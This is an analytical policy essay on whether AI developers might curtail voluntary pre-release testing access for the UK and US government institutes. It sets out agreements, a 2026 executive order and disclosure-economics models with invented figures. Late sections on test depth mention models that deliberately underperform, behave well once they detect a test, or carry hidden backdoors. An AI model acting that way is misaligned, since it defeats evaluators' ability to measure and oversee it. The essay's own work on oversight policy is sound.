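# The risk that adverse government findings lead AI developers to curtail voluntary testing access

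## What government testers receive from AI developers, and on what terms

Governments now employ scientists to test the most advanced AI models, often before their public release. Two of the earliest bodies to do this are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both look for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Neither has a legal right to access the models, so both depend on the goodwill of the companies that build them.

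A company that gives a model to government testers may be supplying the evidence a government later uses to delay or forbid it. A company that expects this has a reason to share less. The strength of that reason depends a good deal on what the testers receive and under what promises.

### The two institutes

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute wrote before the renaming, says its mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe the leading systems are. The staff thought the science was too young for an outside evaluation to certify a model as safe, and they described their work as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and weaknesses.

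The American institute began under the Biden administration as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as CAISI in June 2025, according to its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match President Trump's preferred term for AI. It signed its latest agreements with developers as CAISI.

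The US centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

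In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department and a need to bring the centre's leaders closer to White House decision-making on AI. Critics quoted by ABC News feared that officials might then soften findings to please the industry. A developer could have the opposite concern, because testers who work alongside the people deciding on restrictions are harder to regard as neutral.

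### What a test involves

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model before its developer releases it. AISI's early account lists four methods. Automated tests, which take the fewest resources, are large sets of questions and tasks that a computer can run and grade. In agent evaluations, testers give the model tools and let it work through many steps on its own. A common format is the "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find an item hidden in a target computer system. In expert red-teaming, specialists probe the model for dangerous help. Human uplift studies compare people who work with the model against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies come closest to measuring real danger, but they take too long to run in every field.

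The AI Security Institute arranged these methods in tiers, so that a surprising result in a quick test leads to a slower one. The light tier is automated and takes one to two weeks, including checks and reporting. The standard tier adds manual work to draw out a model's abilities and takes another one to two weeks. The top tier adds full expert red-teaming and sometimes uplift studies, and can take several weeks more. The institute called this tiered system an ideal end state and said tight timelines before release were a key difficulty.

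At a minimum, a developer can let testers send requests to an early version of the model. But developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and often add filters on top, so a tester who meets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. Testers can try to break the safeguards, but that takes days they could have spent measuring the model's underlying ability. A developer can instead provide a version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers "frequently" do this for CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

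Testers may also need technical help from developers. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses methods that include fine-tuning, which is extra training on a particular kind of task, and scaffolding, which is software built around the model to let it use tools or check its own work. If a developer keeps a model's inner workings private, AISI can fine-tune the model only if the developer provides access. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits Anthropic and OpenAI with providing non-public tooling and details of their safeguards. A developer may also share internal documents, such as its own test results, which let an institute check the company's public claims against what its staff found.

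All of this access is voluntary, meaning the developer has no legal duty to grant it and may withdraw it. Access can be extensive in one respect and limited in another. A company might deliver a model early but keep the safeguards on, or remove the safeguards but allow only a week for testing.

### The agreements from 2023 to 2026

The arrangement goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where governments and leading developers agreed that states should take part in testing new models before and after release. This was a political commitment with no penalty for breaking it. AISI's access is still voluntary. The institute uses that word for its work with Anthropic and OpenAI, and *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, described AISI's pre-deployment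 testing as "currently voluntary" in the summer of 2026.

The first formal agreements in the United States, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that the two older agreements continue on renegotiated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

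The May agreements provide for testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research, and they allow work in classified settings. By then, NIST reported, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on leading models not yet released. That total includes assessments made both before and after release, so it does not show how often developers gave access before release. NIST's announcement also specifies no minimum period of access, no notice period for developers who withdraw, and no rule on who may publish results. NIST later removed the announcement from its site, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive.

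The timing of the May agreements makes it less clear how voluntary they were. The White House had started to rethink its hands-off policy after Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous for public release, and by early May, Cybersecurity Dive reported, it was considering mandatory government reviews of all new models. Press reports of possible pre-clearance appeared the day before CAISI announced its new partners. The companies can hardly have negotiated their terms overnight, so those reports did not cause the agreements. Still, companies have more reason to sign voluntary agreements when the government is considering mandatory reviews.

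Neither AISI nor CAISI has the legal power to make a developer hand over models, documents or anything else, or to fine a developer that declines. Some bills would make testing compulsory.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), made the American scheme more elaborate but no more binding. Most of the order is about defending government computer systems. In Section 3, which covers testing, President Trump gave several agencies 60 days to do two things.

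The first was to build a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials. The text gives the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, only a consulting role. An earlier draft had left the Commerce Secretary out of the process entirely, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm. Reuters reports that CAISI nonetheless plays some part in the resulting framework.

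The second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a company can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to what the order calls "other trusted partners". The company and the government choose these partners together, and this early release is meant mainly for operators of critical infrastructure. The general public may get the model later.

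The length of the window was negotiated. According to BGR, the May 2026 draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14. AISI's testing tiers give a rough idea of how much testing would fit, although the American tests need not follow them. At their slowest, the light and standard tiers together take four weeks, which would leave about two days of a 30-day window for the intensive tests that a worrying result would call for. The light tier alone could take up a 14-day window.

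The order attaches conditions to this access, which are to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property protection, together with "use, and nondisclosure requirements". "Use" could refer to a use limit, meaning a legal promise that information given to a regulator will not be used for certain purposes, such as penalties. It could equally mean only a ban on officials copying the model for their own projects. The order leaves this to the framework. Its closing provisions also state that it creates no right enforceable against the government, so a developer wanting a dependable promise would need to find it in a contract or a statute.

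Section 3 ends with a provision that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. A developer may read this as an assurance that the testing scheme will not by itself turn into a licensing requirement. The assurance limits only what officials can do under that section and leaves their other legal powers unchanged. A later order or an act of Congress could also override it.

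Levi and colleagues found no penalties in the order for companies that stay out, but thought such companies could be at a disadvantage in winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. The law firm Ropes & Gray thought the arrangement could become a standard that companies feel obliged to meet, and that those staying out while their rivals take part could face informal pressure.

The White House announced on 3 August that its framework for voluntary AI testing was complete. It did not explain how officials would report the results or which measures they would use, according to Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, so the main companies under test knew something about terms that outsiders could not see.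 The text was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers "as appropriate", so a company may be unable to tell in advance whether its model will cross it. Ropes & Gray raised this point soon after the signing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that the result would lack credibility because the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch a mistake. Under the same arrangement, a developer that chooses to cooperate submits a valuable product to a test it may not be able to see or appeal.

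### The accord of 29 September 2026

In September the White House obtained a further set of promises from the industry. President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes. The companies undertook to set up four layers of control over their most advanced models:

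1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the others.

The accord's layers do not include government testing. The external auditor might do some of what an institute does, but the company hires the auditor. The accord is also not law. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, though the text leaves open that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into legislation. In December the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire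 auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord could strengthen or weaken cooperation with the institutes. If a company shared its auditor's report, government testers could check their own results against it. But a company reluctant to admit an institute could argue that its auditor had already provided an outside review.

### From a finding to a restriction

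An adverse finding is an institute's conclusion that a model has a dangerous capability, misbehaves or has weak safeguards. Developers welcome many such findings. A tester who finds a way around a model's filters helps the developer, provided the developer can fix the fault before release, and both AISI and CAISI present much of their work as this kind of help.

A restriction is a government measure that delays, limits or forbids the development, use or sale of a model. A trigger is a rule or expectation that a finding will lead to a restriction. A trigger need not be written down. If executives believe that ministers would have to act on a certain result, that belief will influence what they share.

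Early on, AISI's staff wanted to identify capability thresholds, measurable levels of ability that "should trigger certain actions to mitigate risk". They did not specify who would have to act, or whether the action would be a repair by the company or an order from the state. In the June order, the NSA's designation of a covered model is a very mild trigger, because it leads to a request for access that the company may refuse. A declaration is an institute's formal statement that a model or group of models has crossed a threshold. It differs from a line in a technical report mainly because it is hard for a government to ignore.

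AI research automation is an example of how much a declaration may affect a developer. The term refers to AI systems doing a large share of AI research and development with little human help. The fear is that such systems would speed up the making of their successors until neither safety testing nor law could keep pace. A government that took this risk seriously might respond to a declaration by delaying the next large training run or limiting how companies use their models internally. Such measures would hurt a developer far more than delaying one product by a few weeks, because they would affect the pace of everything it makes afterwards.

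Outsiders can also hardly establish on their own whether AI is doing a large share of a company's research. Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test its hacking skill, so an institute shut out before release can catch up later. An institute can likewise give a released model sample research problems, but a good score shows only that the model could do some of the work. To learn how much of the work AI actually does, testers would need to know how much of the company's code and how many of its experiments come from AI systems, how often staff have to step in, and whether progress has quickened for the same number of people and computers. For that they would need the company's internal logs and its records of staff time and computing budgets. The most capable system may also be one that the company uses privately and has no plans to sell.

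The existing American terms fit this kind of evidence poorly. The order's benchmarks concern cyber capabilities, and its access window is tied to a coming release, which a purely internal model may never have. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the centre's focus as "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and does not mention AI research automation. AISI has long tested whether models can act autonomously, which is closer to the subject, but those tests cover only the model, not the company around it. An institute would have to ask the developer for the missing records, and the developer would know why it wanted them.

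### The argument in steps

The concern about voluntary testing rests on a five-step argument. The first two steps are premises about law and policy, the third is about what companies expect, and the last two are the supposed consequences.

1. Institutes need consent. They cannot examine an unreleased model, or the work going on inside a company, unless the developer agrees. This condition is access dependence, and for AISI and CAISI it is the present legal position.
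2. Adverse findings can bring restrictions. The June order does not provide for this and excludes licensing under its own testing section, but governments have other powers and can acquire new ones.
3. Developers foresee the restrictions when they decide what to share. Here the secrecy of the American framework may do harm of its own, since a company that cannot see the rules has to guess at them and may guess badly.
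4. Some developers therefore withhold models or cooperate as little as they can. Any such reduction in access is curtailment, whether it takes the form of an open refusal or of later, shorter or shallower testing. The step holds only where the expected cost of a finding outweighs what a company gains from being tested, including free expert help and good standing with the government.
5. Institutes therefore learn less, or learn it later, and a declaration that depends on the missing evidence comes late or not at all.

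## Why an expected bad finding gives a developer reason to hold back

The fourth of those steps, from expecting restrictions to sharing less, depends on a calculation inside the company. A simple version of it fits on one line. Suppose an institute asks to test an unreleased model and the developer is free to refuse. Five quantities matter:

- *L*, the developer's loss if the government restricts the model;
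- *p*, the chance of a restriction if the institute tests the model;
- *q*, the chance of a restriction if the developer refuses the test;
- *B*, the benefits of a test, such as free expertise, credibility and goodwill in government, less the staff time and delay it costs;
- *S*, the cost of a visible refusal.

A developer that agrees can expect B − pL. One that refuses pays S and still runs some risk of a restriction, so it can expect −S − qL. Agreeing is the better choice when the first amount exceeds the second, which rearranges to:

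B + S > (p − q)L

The right-hand side is the expected cost that the test adds. The developer may face a restriction whether or not it allows the test, so only the difference between p and q affects its choice.

### A worked example

The figures here are invented. A restriction would cost the developer $500 million. The chance of one is 10% with a test and 4% without, because the government might learn of the danger in some other way, such as an accident after release. The test brings benefits worth $25 million, and a refusal would cost $15 million in lost standing. Testing adds 6 percentage points to the chance of losing $500 million, an expected cost of $30 million. Against that stand B and S, together worth $40 million, so the developer lets the institute in. Changing one figure at a time gives these results:

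| Change | B + S ($ million) | (p − q)L ($ million) | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 30 | Agrees |
| L rises to $1 billion | 40 | 60 | Refuses |
| p rises to 15% | 40 | 55 | Refuses |
| q falls to zero | 40 | 50 | Refuses |
| q rises to 10% | 40 | 0 | Agrees |
| B falls to $10 million | 25 | 30 | Refuses |
| S falls to zero | 25 | 30 | Refuses |

When q is zero, restrictions reach only the models that an institute has tested, so a developer can avoid the expected loss pL by declining the test. When q equals p, a restriction is equally likely with or without the test, and the developer has no incentive to refuse, however large L is. The gap p − q can also be negative. If officials already suspect a model that is in fact harmless, a clean result makes a restriction less likely, and the developer should want the test.

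The chance p is the chance that testers find something bad multiplied by the chance that the government then acts on it. A 20% chance of an adverse finding and a 50% chance of action would give the 10% in the example. A government could win consent by promising never to act, but its findings would then do little except help companies fix their models. It could instead win consent by making restrictions on untested models more likely, which would let it keep acting on what it found.

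The gap between p and q depends on the danger. Outsiders can test a model's hacking skill once it is on sale, so q may be close to p. For AI research automation, q may be close to zero because outsiders cannot see the internal records that would reveal it. The loss is also larger. If L is $5 billion, q is zero and the other invented figures stay the same, the test has an expected cost of $500 million against the same $40 million. The developer would agree to the test only if p were below 0.8%.

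L is easy to overstate, because a company loses only what a restriction takes away from its own plans. Anthropic itself decided that Claude Mythos was too dangerous for public release, so it would have lost little from a government order forbidding that release. The inequality predicts that a company will hold back mainly when it and the government would disagree about what to do with the same result. A company that disagrees only about how likely errors are also has a reason to refuse, because a mistaken finding can lead to the same restriction as a correct one.

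### The case that withholding should fail

Developers know more than officials about which models would do badly in a test. Those with harmless models are unlikely to receive a bad finding, so they have little reason to refuse testing. Refusals should therefore come disproportionately from developers who expect a bad finding, and officials can infer this too.

Two economists built theories on this kind of inference in the same year. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with closed boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. Buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and he may keep quiet but may not lie. A buyer who hears nothing should assume that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". A seller who announces at least six must have exactly six, since with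 seven he would have said seven. The seller foresees these inferences and discloses the exact number without a law requiring it, even if he is a monopolist whom the buyers will never meet again.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for what he called games of persuasion. One of his examples is a regulated firm facing a regulator. The decision-maker adopts what Milgrom called extreme scepticism, assuming that the other side withholds information only if it is very unfavourable. The other side's best reply is full disclosure.

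Suppose models come in five equally common grades of safety, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), and each developer wants officials to think its model is as safe as possible. If every developer kept quiet, officials would assume the average grade, 3, so developers with a 4 or a 5 would disclose their grades. The average among the silent developers would then be 2, so those with a 3 would disclose too. That would lower the average to 1.5, and those with a 2 would also disclose. At the end of this process, which economists call unravelling, only developers with a 1 would stay silent, and officials could infer their grade from their silence.

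If developers' dealings with institutes worked like this, developers would mostly keep granting access voluntarily. Officials would treat any refusal as a sign of the worst kind of model, which would raise q and S until the developer gained nothing by refusing. The lawyers at Skadden and Ropes & Gray who expected trouble for companies outside the June 2026 framework were anticipating a mild form of this pressure.

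Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed research on disclosure with a focus on healthcare, education and finance, and concluded that unravelling often does not occur in practice. The theory that predicts it depends on demanding conditions. Grossman assumed that anyone can check a seller's claims at negligible cost. Milgrom pointed out that the buyer in his analysis can verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know", but an institute that sees an AI model for two weeks cannot verify such a statement from the developer.

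### Why silence can be safe

A firm may stay silent because it has no news to disclose. Dye modelled this in 1985 and again in *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017). Sellers whose news is bad enough can stay silent and "pool" with sellers who have received no news, because buyers cannot tell the two apart.

A developer can hide a bad grade more easily when many others have nothing to report. Suppose half of all developers have never measured their model, and these models average 3 on the five-grade scale. If the developers who know they have a 1 or a 2 also stay silent, the average among all silent developers is about 2.6. A developer with a 3 still gains by disclosing, but one with a 2 does better by staying silent, so those with a 1 or a 2 do not disclose. If only a tenth of developers had never measured their model, the silent average would be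 low enough for those with a 2 to disclose too, and only those with a 1 would hide their grade.

Leading AI companies can hardly claim ignorance of their models' hacking and biological weapons capabilities, since the September accord commits them to monitoring what their models can do. They can more plausibly claim ignorance about AI research automation, because a company can keep all the relevant logs without ever adding them up. A developer may also refuse testing for innocent reasons, such as fear that its model will leak or that a test will delay the model's release, and an official cannot easily distinguish these motives from a wish to conceal.

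Observers can also be too trusting. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the theory in a laboratory game played for money. In each round, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or left the report blank. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Senders could not claim that they didn't know the number, so unravelling should have been almost complete.

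In the experiment reported in the 2015 version of *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, senders reported good numbers and withheld bad ones. They disclosed less often than the theory predicts, and receivers underestimated how bad the withheld numbers were. Senders' stated beliefs about what receivers would do were accurate on average, and those who expected more trusting receivers withheld more. Senders earned more when receivers guessed higher, so if receivers guess 2.5 whenever they see a blank, a sender with a 2 earns more by withholding it.

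It is unclear how far this applies to governments. Jin and colleagues found that many of the receivers were not sceptical enough "in the absence of repeated feedback", whereas an institute's staff are experts who repeatedly deal with the same few companies. But the staff get useful feedback only if they eventually learn what a withheld model could do. They may find out when the company releases the model, but perhaps never if the company uses it only in-house.

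The theory also applies less well to governments than to buyers. Grossman's buyer is free to pay less for a box when the seller stays silent about its contents. An official who suspects the worst of an untested model may lack the legal power to act on that suspicion, and a court may ask for evidence that only a test could supply. Treating a refusal as evidence of a problem is called an adverse inference, and it affects the developer's decision only if it has consequences for the developer. Grossman's buyer can also see the box, whereas a government may not know that an internal model exists. If nobody asks to test the model, the developer has no request to refuse.

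### When a duty to disclose discourages testing

The seller of apples looks in the box privately and then decides what to say. A developer that lets a government institute test its model can't decide afterward whether to tell the government the result, because the testers see it themselves. By agreeing to the test, the developer in effect commits to disclosing whatever the test shows, so if it wants to keep bad results private, it has to refuse the test.

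*The Economics of Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1984) studies this problem for a consumer product that the seller can test for free. If the law lets the seller withhold results, buyers assume that a silent seller has tested and got a bad result, so the seller tests and publishes. If the law requires sellers to publish any result they have, buyers can believe that a seller who publishes nothing has not tested. The seller may then prefer not to test at all, so a rule meant to inform buyers can leave them with less information.

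Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, nevertheless favoured requiring sellers to disclose what they know. In his model, investigating costs money, and sellers who may withhold findings investigate too much because they profit from good news and can hide bad news. On this view, some of the testing that a disclosure duty discourages would have been wasteful.

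Bar-Gill and Porat (2017), in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law*, object that Shavell's result depends on buyer and seller knowing equally little at the start. In their example, a homeowner suspects that there is water under her foundations. If she must disclose any surveyor's report, she may prefer not to order one and to sell her house alongside sounder houses that nobody has surveyed. Owners who are confident about their foundations hire surveyors to set themselves apart. When the information is mainly useful for repairing damage, this means that the owners who investigate are the ones least likely to need it.

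Developers are more like the homeowner than Shavell's sellers, because they have usually worked with a model before an institute sees it and may have some idea of what testing will find. They may therefore volunteer the models that least need testing, so a high participation rate would be weak evidence that the dangerous ones are being tested.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) found that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure makes the best use of what firms already know, but firms learn more about their products when they are free to keep quiet, and consumers benefit from the extra good news that firms then disclose. This argument for voluntary disclosure is weak for dangerous AI capabilities, since a government mainly needs the bad news, which firms suppress.

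Polinsky and Shavell added that if a government could perfectly control how much firms investigate, it should also make them disclose. American rules already require some tests, such as checking that a bicycle's brakes work for a 150-pound rider or that a mattress resists a 30-minute flame. Regulators can write such rules once they know which test to require, but for AI research automation, institutes would first have to agree on a measure.

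Companies may also cut back on their own tests. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2017), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, modelled a firm that can look for information about its product and hide bad results at the risk of a fine, with drug trials as the main example. Stricter enforcement made the firm hide less but also search less, only partly because it feared a fine. When inspectors look for hidden results and find none, the public trusts a silent firm more, so the firm has less to gain from a favourable test. Dye's 2017 analysis also indicates that larger penalties for nondisclosure can reduce disclosure.

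For AI, losing internal tests would be worse than losing government ones, because engineers rely on internal tests to discover that a model needs stronger safeguards. If officials could demand every result, a company worried about bad findings might test less, and then neither the company nor the government would know about the danger.

Dahm and colleagues, drawing on their earlier work, describe a partial remedy from drug research. A public register of trials shows whether a firm has looked for information, and a database of results lets a firm show that its trial was inconclusive. A firm that has run a trial but reports nothing then looks suspicious again. A register of AI companies' internal tests could do the same, but a company could still avoid that suspicion by running fewer tests. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, found that a seller who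 starts out uninformed prefers not to test if testing is costly and buyers can see which test, if any, the seller chose. AI developers are seldom so uninformed, and officials would have reason to ask why a company had stopped measuring something it used to measure.

### Lighter consequences for those who come forward

A government can also reduce what a cooperative company stands to lose. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, studied laws that invite offenders to report themselves. A factory that has a 10% chance of being caught after a spill and fined $1 million faces an expected fine of $100,000. If the law charges factories that report their own spills slightly less than $100,000, they will report, and the law will deter spills almost as well as before. The authority also saves the cost of detecting the reported spills, and the factories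 that report avoid the risk of the full fine.

The same idea works in the access inequality once the loss can depend on how the government learned of the danger. Write L₁ for the loss after a test that the developer agreed to, and L₂ for the loss after discovery by other means. The developer now agrees when:

B + S > pL₁ − qL₂

In the invented example, the developer refused testing when a restriction would cost it $1 billion with or without a voluntary test. It would agree if the loss after a voluntary test (L₁) fell below $800 million. L₁ must be lower still if discovery by other means is less likely. If such discovery were impossible (q = 0), L₁ would have to fall below $400 million, a cut of more than 60%. The most leniency is therefore needed for dangers that can be found only in a company's own records.

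Kaplow and Shavell wrote about sanctions, but a restriction is only partly a sanction. A fine for a spill comes after the harm, so reducing it doesn't expose anyone to the spill. Delaying a dangerous model is meant to prevent harm, so the government cannot shorten the delay by 60% as a reward without exposing people to some of the danger. It has more freedom to reduce any penalties it adds to the delay, such as fines and bad publicity. It could also help a cooperative company fix the model, so that the restriction can safely end sooner. If most of L comes from the delay itself, these concessions may not be enough.

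### Repeated dealings

Developers release many models, so refusing a test today can cost them benefits on later ones. Suppose refusing ended the relationship and lost the developer $25 million in benefits on each of the next four models, none of which faced a serious risk of restriction. Agreeing would then be worth $140 million instead of $40 million, before discounting for delay. That would cover the $60 million expected cost if L is $1 billion.

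If executives believe that a declaration on AI research automation would result in a licensing law that replaces voluntary testing, they have little future cooperation to protect by allowing the test that leads to the declaration. They might also reasonably doubt that one official's promise of leniency would bind the next, since the US centre lost two directors in 2026.

Repeated testing can also make a developer more cautious. Testers who have studied one model know better where to look in its successor, which may raise p. Even if an early test brings no restriction, it may lead to a later test that does. This matters less if the institute could learn the same things from the public version of the earlier model.

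### Competition between developers

Much of the loss from a restriction may come from customers moving to rivals in the meantime. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the $500 million loss in the first example comes from a three-month delay and consists of $200 million in postponed sales and $300 million in customers who move to a competitor. If the government delayed every comparable model at once, the $300 million loss would largely disappear. The expected cost of the test would then fall from $30 million to as little as $12 million, and the developer would have much less reason to refuse it.

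Restrictions that also apply to competitors do not remove the loss entirely. Customers may switch to foreign developers outside the government's reach. The same delay may also hurt a leading company more than a weaker one if it gives the weaker one time to catch up.

There is reason to doubt that competition alone will make developers open, even though a firm with a good result can use it to win customers and does not mind what its rivals lose. *Quality Disclosure and Competition* (Levin, Peck and Ye, 2005) examines firms that pay to disclose the quality of their products. It finds that expected disclosure is higher when one monopolist controls both products than when two firms compete. The result does not carry over directly to AI developers, because the firms in the paper hold back to avoid the cost of disclosure, not because they fear a restriction.

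Rivals can still make refusing harder by agreeing to testing. A company that refuses alone has to explain itself to customers and officials, which it would not have to do if four others also refused. S therefore grows as more competitors agree, and B may grow too if government buyers begin to expect a test.

Rivals may also do some of the testing. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, studied firms that test each other's products in the hope of getting them blocked from sale. They found that relying on these tests works well when an industry has a moderate number of firms, all selling good products under well-known brands. That describes the leading AI companies fairly well. A rival that reported a dangerous capability would raise q for a developer that had avoided the institute. But rivals can normally test only what a company has released,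 so their tests help least with internal models. Plambeck and Taylor also found that a regulator's own testing crowds out testing by competitors.

When a finding about one model would lead to restrictions on everyone, each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. Suppose that two companies have similar models, that testing either model would give an institute all the evidence it needs, and that a common restriction would cost each company $1 billion. The chance of a restriction is 10% if at least one company agrees to a test and 4% if neither does. If the first company has agreed, the second does not raise the chance of a restriction by agreeing too, and it gains the $40 million in B and S. If the first has refused, agreeing would add $60 million to the second's expected loss, which is more than the $40 million it would gain, so it refuses as well. Either outcome is stable,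 so the companies could both agree or both refuse, depending on what each expects of the other. An institute would do better to ask both companies at once, with each company's agreement taking effect only if the other also signs.

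## How cooperation can shrink without a refusal

A developer that dislikes both a full test and an open refusal can agree to a shallow test. In the earlier example with a possible loss of $1 billion, a full test was worth −$75 million to the developer ($25 million in benefits less a 10% chance of the loss), and a refusal was worth −$55 million. Suppose a shallow test would miss enough to lower the chance of a restriction from 10% to 7%, and would still bring $20 million in benefits. It would be worth −$50 million, which is better than either alternative. The developer would avoid the cost of refusing (S) because that cost falls only on companies that visibly refuse.

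Openly refusing a test began to look riskier in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) treats this as the step that made the testing framework voluntary in name only. Such pressure makes companies less likely to refuse a test, but it does little to stop them from allowing a poor one, since officials may not recognise it as poor.

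Companies have considerable freedom to reduce cooperation without refusing access. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note that developers usually grant outsiders access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that they can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

### Which version, how early and for how long

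Companies save many versions of a model during training and keep adjusting it until release. Testers who get an early version can't conclude that the released model lacks an ability, because later training may add it, while those who get only the final version can't tell when a dangerous ability appeared. A company can also change the model or its filters partway through a test, so that earlier and later results are no longer comparable. Harrington and Vermeulen (2024), in *External researcher access to closed foundation models*, looked at six developers and found that most told researchers too little about such changes for the researchers' results to be reproducible.

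If a test ends the day before launch, the testers may still describe a danger accurately, but the company has no time to fix it, and the government can respond only by stopping a launch already under way. If access comes after the launch, testers face the public version's safeguards and usage limits.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) say in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that testers with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they tend to find only the obvious weaknesses. The institute can therefore learn from a short test that finds something, but learns very little from one that finds nothing. AISI and Apollo Research, a private testing organisation, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice for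 general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The American 30-day window contains 20 to 22 weekdays, so it roughly matches the European figure if the company grants all of it.

### Safeguards, visible reasoning and depth

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows whether an ordinary user could get dangerous help from it, but not what a thief could do with a stolen copy or an employee with an unfiltered one. Testers can measure the model's underlying ability by turning the safeguards off, but then they learn nothing about how well the safeguards work. They therefore need to be able to switch between the two, and Charnock and colleagues include that option in even the lowest of their three levels of access.

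Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers may show outsiders this "chain of thought" in full, in summary or not at all. Without the full text, a tester has trouble telling whether a model that failed a task lacked the ability or deliberately underperformed. The tester also can't easily check whether a model behaved well because it had detected the test, a concern Apollo raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception.

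The three levels differ mainly in how far testers can look inside the model:

- With black-box access, testers send requests and read the answers.
- With grey-box access, they also see some internal data, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, and can fine-tune it.
- With white-box access, they can examine and alter all of its internal workings.

Testers with only black-box access can't confidently rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular input triggers. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a closed model as of January 2026.

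### How many queries and how much help

Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 1% of attempts. Testers who make 50 attempts have a 61% chance of seeing no dangerous answer, and after 50 clean attempts they can rule out only rates above about 6%. With 300 attempts, the chance of missing the behaviour falls to 5%. A cap on queries can therefore cause testers to miss a real danger, and a determined attacker would make more than 50 attempts. Grey-box access partly compensates, because testers who can see the model's internal probabilities need fewer attempts to estimate how often it does something.

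Testers also depend on the company's staff. If the institute waits two days for an engineer to fix a faulty connection, it loses 40% of a five-day test. Without the company's own scaffolding, it can't conclude much about how the model performs when the company uses it, because scaffolding can change the same model's performance a good deal.

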